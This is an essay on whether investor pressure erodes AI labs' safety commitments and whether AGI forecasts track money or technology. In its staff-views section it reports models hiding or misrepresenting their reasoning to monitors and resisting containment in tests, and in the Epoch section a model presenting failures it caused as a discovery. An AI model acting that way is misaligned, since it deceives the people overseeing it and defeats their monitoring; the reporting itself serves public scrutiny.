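Anthropic's shares began trading at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Investors who pay that price are counting on years of fast growth. A company cannot easily promise them that growth while also promising the public that it will stop if its models become too dangerous.

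The pressure comes mostly from what a company does once investors believe in its growth. Selling shares obliges it to do very little, since it never has to pay the money back. But it then signs long contracts for computing power, pays its staff partly in shares, and sometimes accepts conditions to raise more money. These obligations make delay expensive, so the company becomes reluctant to promise it.

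### How obligations raise the cost of waiting

Rijo reports that Anthropic's long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, had grown to about $895 billion by November 2026. Suppose a new model would bring in $6 billion in its first quarter, and serving customers would take $3 billion of computing power. If the company rents computers only when it needs them, it gives up $3 billion of profit by delaying the release a quarter. If it has to pay for the computers anyway, it gives up the full $6 billion, although it can use them for other work in the meantime, including safety research.

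If a company rented computing only as needed, delays would cost it little, but it would pay higher prices. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its long contracts, and this was one of the main reasons it made an operating loss. A company that expects to grow therefore has a good reason to sign long contracts early, even if it does not want to weaken its safety policy.

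In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. It removed the promise on February 24, 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The company replaced it with regular risk reports, recommendations for the whole industry, and goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

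The timing is weak evidence that investors wanted the change, because a company that raises money this often makes most of its decisions close to a funding round. Kaplan gave competition as the reason, and competition would also put pressure on a laboratory without shareholders. But investors' money pays for much of that competition, so it could have weakened the promise even if no investor asked for the change.

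That same month, Anthropic kept a different commitment. When it held to the limits on military use that had caused its dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) recounts. Nolan reports that a district court called the government's actions retaliatory in August, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in September.

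Anthropic kept the commitment that put its government business at risk and dropped the one that could have made it fall behind the leading laboratories. That fits the title of Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. But two cases can't establish a pattern, and in February nobody at Anthropic could have known how much the Pentagon dispute would cost.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

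OpenAI started with a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. A non-profit controlled the business, and a cap set in 2019 limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their money. If one of them put in $10 million and her stake grew to be worth $5 billion, she would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the other $4 billion. Once she reached the cap, further growth would earn her nothing, so she would have little financial reason to oppose a delay. Until then, she would want growth as much as any other shareholder.

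*The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would hardly limit returns, since it would reach about 620 times after ten years and more than 3,800 times after twenty.

The non-profit's control was weaker than its legal authority suggested. In November 2023 its board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Investors had no vote. But nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and many of them had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days. Some of the staff were surely loyal to him or angry at the board, and the directors never said that the dispute was about safety. Still, the episode showed that a board with full legal authority could lose to employees who were free to leave and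 had a lot of money at stake.

Investors then began to put their demands in writing. In the October 2024 round, they reportedly obtained the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured by the end of the year. These terms are some of the best evidence for the critics' argument because they show directly what the investors wanted.

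OpenAI's investors got most of what they wanted. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, and gave all shareholders ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, and Microsoft received about 27 percent. Altman had argued that the cap made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many competitors. The change matters most if AI becomes as valuable as the growth narrative implies, because the non-profit would have received most of the gains above the cap.

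The investors didn't get everything. OpenAI first proposed that the non-profit give up control, but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Foundation still appoints the board, and its safety committee can halt a release. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general that directors would set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify that agreement if the structure got in the way of a stock listing at a reasonable price.

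### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose. Anthropic's prospectus describes that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty allows directors to choose caution but doesn't require it. On paper, OpenAI's agreement requires more of its directors when safety is at issue.

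Anthropic relies more on who holds the votes. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Ewan Kingston, who studies business ethics, notes that directors chosen by the trust became a majority only in April 2026. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and others with backgrounds in global health, national security and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

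The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Amodei owned only about 2 percent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so ordinary shares wouldn't have kept the founders in charge. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the joint share follows the public's vote if most of the founders can't agree, and that it disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the arrangement for 90 days. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares.

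The founders also have money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion. A founder with that much is unlikely to fear poverty if the share price falls, but money may not motivate the founders anyway. They could want the company to lead because they think its rivals are dangerous.

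The trust can also be overruled. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft its original design as the company's lawyers, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the design let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. As Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them.

| Source of pressure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
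|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' votes | The Foundation appoints the board | The trust elects most directors, and the founders control most other votes |
| Executives who want to go faster | The Foundation can replace the directors | The trust can replace its directors, unless founders and employees overrule it |
| Employees who threaten to leave | They defeated the board in 2023 | No special protection |
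| Computing bills and faster rivals | No protection | No protection |

Both structures are good at stopping outside shareholders from voting out a cautious board, but shareholders could still put pressure on the board by selling their shares. A falling share price cuts the value of employees' pay and makes it harder to raise money for more computers.

A company's structure was also a poor predictor of whether it would slow down in the summer of 2026. In August OpenAI delayed its Astra model over possible critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a bit of a reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Two weeks later OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but limit its strongest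 hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

### Slowing down alone or with others

Anthropic has been fairly consistent about what it will do alone. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially for its listing, it said in a report that the world should have the option to slow AI development (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). The report also argued that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one, according to a summary by Fudan University.

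Amodei drew the line more exactly in September. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has since begun working with such evaluators. The other two depend on other companies and governments. The first step costs little in sales because evaluators can watch a company without slowing it down, though their reports might embarrass it.

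A rough calculation shows why a company would rather pause with its rivals than alone. Suppose a pause delays every future payout of a $2 trillion company by one year. If investors require a 10 percent annual return, the company loses about 9 percent of its value, or $180 billion. If it pauses alone and rivals permanently take a third of its business, it loses almost $800 billion in total. But someone who cared only about safety might also prefer a joint pause, since other laboratories would keep building if only one paused. One would therefore expect Anthropic's position from a company protecting its lead or from one worried about catastrophe.

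In November Amodei went further and called for laws that include speed limits, to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. But he still thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, which the company would judge for itself.

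Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes Amodei's essay but wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown within the United States wouldn't be enough. If he is right, the kind of slowdown that a listed company can most easily support is too short to work. His view depends on a pessimistic estimate of how hard alignment is. Amodei evidently disagrees, since he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

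### What staff said in November 2026

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had become very hard to contain or control in tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

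Several employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety and had lost touch with how serious the risks were. A researcher quoted earlier, in September, by Fortune (2026) gave a somewhat different account, saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both accounts could be true if senior researchers worry more than junior ones and executives worry less than either, or if executives worry a great deal and carry on anyway.

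Mills's two dozen sources are unnamed and too few to show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees. But several people have said similar things under their own names, including Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic. The accounts are good evidence that people close to the models feel a conflict between growth and caution, though weaker evidence about what executives will do.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. It also said a model isn't necessarily safe just because nobody outside the company can use it.

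Some people inside the companies see internal use as the solution. This kind of caution is financially attractive. The company gives up some sales, but it can still use the model to speed up its own research and make products in mathematics or science, so it keeps growing and its computers still bring in revenue. But the danger remains if the model can do harm from inside the company. Unreleased models were behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After disclosing such break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring (Fortune, 2026), but pausing an evaluation costs far less than pausing a product.

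### Campaign money

Laws that bind every company at once could reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, so their content matters a great deal to investors. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in initial backing. It favours a single national framework over separate state laws and opposes candidates who want stricter rules. Its model was Fairshake, a campaign group funded by cryptocurrency companies and Andreessen Horowitz. Most of the candidates Fairshake backed in 2024 won.

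The campaign group Leading the Future raised about $125 million in 2025, a large sum in American politics but less than Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. Funding such a group would make sense for the largest AI companies if it had even a slight chance of preventing a rule that would delay their products by a few months. They would only need to expect their sales to keep growing, not believe that AI will transform the economy.

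AI money also supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to back them, and Anthropic gave $20 million to the group's campaign arm in February 2026. The contest was therefore partly between AI companies, which suggests that growth money does not always oppose regulation.

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both groups' records therefore reflect which candidates they picked in a Democratic year more than what their money bought. Still, a large budget couldn't guarantee the industry a friendly Congress. Transformer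 considered strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

### Sacks and Clark

The dispute over Anthropic's motives became public in October 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said he was both optimistic about the technology and deeply afraid of it, and he wanted the public to press AI companies to disclose more. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

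Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. Amodei answered at more length a week later, pointing out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

The exemption is strong evidence against the claim about start-ups, because a company trying to keep small rivals out would want the law to cover them. It is weaker evidence against the charge of self-interest, because Anthropic was already publishing a safety policy, so the law required little change from it and obliged its large competitors to publish one too. Sacks also had an interest, as a venture capitalist whose industry gains when start-ups face few rules. We can't tell from either man's motives whether the law was a good one.

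Clark has since said more about slowing down. Anthropic's June 2026 report, which he wrote with Marina Favaro, took a conditional approach to a pause that was less alarming to investors than his essay might have suggested. Clark also has a founder's stake in the company. A better test of Sacks's charge would be whether Anthropic supports rules that hurt it more than its rivals. Limits on AI improving itself are fairly close to such rules because Anthropic's business plan depends on such improvement, though they would bind its rivals too.

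### What growth pays for

Supporters of the commercial approach argue that growth makes safety work possible. Researchers need advanced models to study how advanced models misbehave, and those models cost billions of dollars. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models available then to understand dangerous ones would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine of insight". That is plausible, but it also means researchers get their evidence from the capabilities they worry about.

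Some evidence supports the argument that a leading company can raise standards. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a similar framework that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and SB 53 later required large developers to publish one. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. But when both OpenAI and Anthropic make their commitments depend on what rivals do, one careless company can also lower the standard for everyone.

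In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long criticism on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' practices. CA23 thinks the company's real plan is to build the most capable AI it can control, then stop and use its lead for alignment research. But that lead may be less than a month, in which case years of growth would have given Anthropic influence but almost no time for this research.

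Delay also harms people whom AI could help. Anthropic tells investors that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The point is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A company that profits from speed has an obvious reason to make this argument, but delay would harm patients just as much if a charity were building the models.

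Suppose AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, and a one-year slowdown delayed all of that benefit by a year, so that 10 million more people died. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the slowdown would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. The number of added deaths would probably be lower than 10 million, since drug trials would delay many cures however fast AI advanced. On these numbers, someone who thinks the risk is close to zero should reject the slowdown, while someone who accepts Amodei's odds of 10 to 25 percent should want it even if it removed only a small part of the danger.

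## Whether the story follows the money or the technology

Whether a slowdown would save lives depends on whether the forecasts behind it are roughly right, and knowing who profits from a forecast can't settle that. An estate agent has an obvious reason to say that a house is near a good school, but that reason has no bearing on where the school is. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

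A motive does matter when the speaker's word is most of the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and an independent expert then predicts that it will. If the expert would predict this 80 percent of the time when AGI was coming and 20 percent of the time when it wasn't, she should raise her estimate to 63 percent. A founder who is raising money would make the same prediction almost regardless, say 95 percent of the time if AGI was coming and 85 percent if it wasn't, so his prediction should raise her estimate only to 32 percent. That is still a slight increase, so a critic is wrong to treat the pitch itself as a sign that the technology is failing. The reader should also discount the claims of a critic who has a book to sell, because he has a motive too.

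Readers don't need to discount a claim for the company's motives when outsiders can check it. On November 20, 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The company had a very strong motive to impress people, but the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Sutherland (2026) reported the same day, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that all 175,187 modules had compiled and that two independently written checking programs had accepted the full proof. He ran the checks with Anthropic's own coding tool, but dozens of other people also compiled the proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified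 that the proof was correct.

Companies often hold the evidence that would count against the claims in their pitches. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its internal target. Outsiders learned of the miss from a newspaper because OpenAI is still private, whereas Anthropic, which was about to list, disclosed a disappointing quarter in its prospectus.

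Selective publication can mislead people even when every number is accurate. If a company tests a model on twenty kinds of work and publishes the five best results, a reader will think the model is better than it is. Tests that outsiders choose and grade are therefore much better evidence than results a company selects itself.

### The idea before the money

If venture capital produced the story, the story should have appeared after the money did. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought such a machine would more likely than not be built by the end of the century.

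Good, who worked at an Oxford college and a government computing laboratory and had no shares to sell, even put a price on the machine. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100,000 million to the world, and Good suggested valuing the machine at a million times that, or a "megakeynes", though he added that "the sign is uncertain". A megakeynes is £100,000 trillion, far more than Anthropic's figure of $30 trillion a year.

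Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Venture capital was an established industry by then, but venture capitalists had little interest in general AI, which had disappointed its funders in the 1980s.

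Growth that accelerates towards infinity is an old idea too. In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade of the paper, and about 8 billion people were alive on that date.

These cases rule out the claim that companies invented the story to raise money. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that venture finance made the machine's arrival seem imminent. Good allowed up to 35 years and Vinge up to 37, while founders now speak of a few. However, a sincere person with a fixed date would also give a shorter forecast each year. Someone who accepted Vinge's outer limit of 2030 would have said "within 37 years" in 1993 and "within five years" in 2025.

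Forecasters without investors have also tended to predict fairly near dates. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI, the earliest from 1950, and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. Most of the early forecasts were wrong. Seventy years of poor forecasting give a sceptic good reason to distrust near dates, whether or not venture capital is involved.

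### Who gives the earliest dates

If money shapes what people say about AGI, those who gain from its early arrival should predict it sooner than those who don't. The forecasts below come from 2023 and 2024, before most of the recent jump in what models can do.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | March 2024 | AI will pass human tests within five years |
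| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site | December 2024 | Even odds of AGI by about 2031 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, after leaving Google | May 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years |
| 2,778 AI researchers | Late 2023 | Even odds by 2047 that machines outperform people at every task |
| The same researchers | Late 2023 | Even odds by 2116 that machines could fully automate every occupation |

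The executives are at the top, as the critics would predict. The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, since Amodei gave the earliest date he thought possible and the researchers gave a midpoint. Hinton, who thinks the industry is dangerously careless, and the anonymous users of Metaculus are closer to the executives than to the academic survey. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI on bad terms, gave a forecast as early as anyone's.

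The last two rows differ by 69 years, although the same people answered both questions. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do nearly every job, so the researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording. That makes it risky to treat the survey as a neutral standard and attribute every earlier date to salesmanship. The gap also matters for investors, because a $30 trillion market depends on automating jobs, and researchers gave the much later date for that.

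Executives might also predict earlier dates because they see new models first. Comparing past forecasts with what happened can help separate knowledge from salesmanship. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records on world events gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists in the tournament gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. This is only one question, and AI has done unusually well in mathematics, but it shows that people without a financial interest can also be badly wrong, in this case by underestimating progress.

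Affiliation doesn't determine opinion either. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun argued for years that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, even as the company spent billions on them. He left in late 2025 to found a start-up that builds a different kind of system, and his scepticism about language models is now part of its pitch.

Financial interest could explain why executives' forecasts differ by several years from those of informed outsiders, but not the belief that very capable AI is coming this century. Still, several years matter a lot to a venture fund. A fund that invested in 2024 can sell its shares in time if AGI arrives in 2028. If AGI arrives in 2040, the fund will have closed, and its managers will have missed their target despite being right about the technology.

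### Laboratories that other people pay for

DeepMind is close to a natural experiment because one of its founders forecast when human-level AI would arrive both before and after the company's funding changed. Shane Legg wrote on his blog in 2011, when DeepMind depended on venture investors, that he expected human-level AI around 2028. Google bought the company in 2014 and has paid for its research since then, mostly out of advertising profits. In October 2023 Legg still gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, so the new source of money had no visible effect on his forecast.

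His colleague Demis Hassabis has been more cautious about timing than his rivals at venture-backed companies. In April 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, and that September he called it "nonsense" to say that existing models have PhD-level intelligence. Yet he also talks about colonising the galaxy. A laboratory with a rich parent company may be able to predict a later date, while the scale of the story may depend more on what its founders believe. But Google is a listed company whose shareholders want growth, so its laboratory isn't free from financial pressure.

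Chinese laboratories vary more. The hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, and Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, runs both. He told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the goal was AGI, which might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. He also said that he had no plans to raise money soon and that his problem was access to chips. This is good evidence that someone can believe in AGI without needing to persuade investors, though Liang had certainly read what OpenAI was saying. Hof lists DeepSeek among the companies that attracted venture investment in October 2026, so it is no longer an example of a laboratory without venture investors. Comparing what Liang says about AGI now with what he said before he took the money could soon provide better evidence.

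Alibaba funds its models from online shopping and cloud computing. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and only the beginning of a path to superintelligence. Alibaba's shares rose that day to their highest price in almost four years, so stock market investors evidently reward this story too. The Chinese government, by contrast, wants productive factories and has little use for a story about expansion across the universe. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption, and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

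Laboratories with very different owners are therefore pursuing much the same goal, which fits poorly with the idea that venture capital created it. But the version of the story that predicts the earliest arrival and the largest market is most common among companies raising money or supporting a share price.

### Crypto, the metaverse and late promises

Crypto and the metaverse had the same investors and the same kind of growth narrative as AI. Andreessen Horowitz raised $4.5 billion for a crypto fund in May 2022. In March 2022, Citi estimated that the metaverse could be an $8 trillion to $13 trillion market by 2030. Facebook changed its name to Meta to show its commitment to the metaverse, and lost more than $70 billion on its metaverse division between 2021 and 2025. In the autumn of 2022, its main virtual world had fewer than 200,000 monthly users.

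El Salvador tried hardest to make the crypto story come true. It made bitcoin legal tender in September 2021 and gave $30 worth to each citizen who downloaded a government wallet. Economists who surveyed households the next year found that most people who downloaded the wallet stopped using it after spending the bonus. To meet a condition of a loan from the International Monetary Fund, the government let businesses refuse bitcoin in January 2025, a month after its price first passed $100,000. Some crypto products have found users, mainly digital dollars that people send abroad, but crypto hasn't replaced banks as promised.

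Investors can spend tens of billions of dollars on a growth narrative and get very little for it. This counts against the strongest reading of the feedback loop between money and computing power, in which belief is nearly enough to bring about the promised future. Something about AI has allowed it to improve with investment in a way that virtual worlds did not.

Predictions about AI have also missed their dates. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology. In April 2019, Elon Musk promised more than a million self-driving Tesla taxis on the road the following year. Tesla gave its first paid rides in June 2025, with an employee in each car to watch for mistakes. The missed promise didn't hurt investors,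 since Tesla's shares rose more than eightfold in 2020.

Musk had an obvious financial motive and Hinton had much less of one, but they made similar mistakes. Both assumed that a system that did well at the central task would quickly learn to do the rest of the job. A radiologist also talks to other doctors, decides which scans a patient needs and takes responsibility for the result. Sam Altman made a milder version of the same forecast in January 2025, when he wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce.

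### What models could do by late 2026

The best direct test of Altman's forecast is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), introduced ten months after he made it. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and count the project as automated if a reasonable client would find the AI's version at least as good. The best agent at the time automated 2.5 percent of the projects, so Altman's forecast did not come true in 2025.

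He would have had a much better case a year later. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, partly because the testers gave the models better software tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) then reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 on November 9, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

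A score of 41.3 percent doesn't mean a client could dismiss 41.3 percent of her freelancers, because she doesn't know in advance which projects the AI will get right. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 per project, the AI costs $20, and checking its work costs $60. The client tries the AI on 100 projects and pays a freelancer to redo the ones that fail.

| Success rate | Total cost | Compared with hiring freelancers for all 100 |
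|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $66,500 | 11% more |
| 15.8% | $58,520 | 2% less |
| 41.3% | $43,220 | 28% less |

On these numbers, AI was a waste of money in October 2025, roughly broke even with Fable 5, and became clearly worth using only in November 2026. A model can improve sixfold before its users gain anything, and then the gains come quickly. The client would save even more if she could repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. A 28 percent saving is large for her, but if such work made up 5 percent of all costs in the economy, total costs would fall by only 1.4 percent.

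Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got less flattering results when it tested the models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded them on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little space to respond, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models.

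Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. Yet Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had just reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks.

The contrast is partly real and partly a result of how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October test, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers remove each task that a model masters, only tasks that models fail will remain. Still, the remaining tasks are ordinary office work, and a company that wanted to replace Epoch's staff with AI would have been disappointed.

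Hong and her co-authors also explain why models of the same generation can produce both a theorem and a muddled graphic. AI does best on clearly defined tasks and worst on those that need judgment, and developers sometimes train models towards the benchmarks. The claims that outsiders can check most easily therefore tend to be about what AI does best. The Riemann proof deserves full trust, but a reader who generalised from it to every kind of work would repeat Hinton's mistake about radiologists.

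Amodei's forecast of powerful AI by 2026 has turned out better than the academic survey would have suggested. Among other things, he described a system that could prove unsolved theorems, and an AI system has now done so. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" AGI if AGI means matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick, a business professor who had early access to the model, leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs, which together cover much of the $30 trillion.

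### Revenue and productivity

Customers' spending is harder to dispute than a benchmark result. Nolan reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Neither crypto nor the metaverse produced similar growth, and most of the critics' main texts appeared before it happened. Critics can still argue that the company's valuation is too high or the market estimate absurd, but they can't say that it has only a story to sell.

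Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second. The quarter's $17 billion amounts to $68 billion a year, only slightly above Anthropic's pace in July, though the two measures may not match exactly. Lower prices and discounts cost the company about $600 million, an early sign that competition passes some of the gains to customers. Growth of 47 percent a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year.

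The effects on the wider economy are much harder to find, and measured productivity gains remain small. In one of the more careful studies, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. They found that chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their time and had no detectable effect on earnings or hours. Their data end in 2024, before useful agents were available, so the study is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

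In more recent figures, American unemployment fell to 4 percent in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and the rate fell partly because people stopped looking for work. From these figures, AI doesn't appear to be replacing a large part of the workforce.

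Small gains so far are weak evidence about the next ten years. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s. After about a decade, it returned to roughly its old rate. Computers had raised the level of output, which is less than the endless expansion described in the growth narrative about AI.

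### Falling shares and better models

On the Friday that Alpöge released his proof, the Nasdaq, an American index with many technology companies, fell 5.28 percent and lost all its gains for the year, as AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reported. Over the week it fell 10 percent, its worst weekly drop since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value.

Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, reads this as a judgment on how companies finance AI rather than on AI itself. Jensen Huang had briefly left Nvidia, and Anthropic's debut had tested how much investors would pay. Interest rates were rising, which lowers the price of growth stocks more than most. The European Central Bank had found that most of the large American cloud companies were spending more than their businesses brought in and borrowing to cover the gap. None of this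 was about whether models were improving, and Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier.

David Cahn, an early-stage investor, put the case most strongly at the end of November, when he argued in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026) that AI shares were falling while the technology had "never been stronger". In his view, investors had confused AI with the boom in spending on chips and data centres, which had become unsustainable. Meanwhile, he was seeing models design chips and circuit boards and do PhD-level battery research. He relies mostly on demonstrations and company announcements, and the distinction between healthy technology and bloated infrastructure spending suits him because he invests in start-ups that use AI rather than in data centres. But the Remote Labor Index and the Riemann proof independently support his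 main point about the technology.

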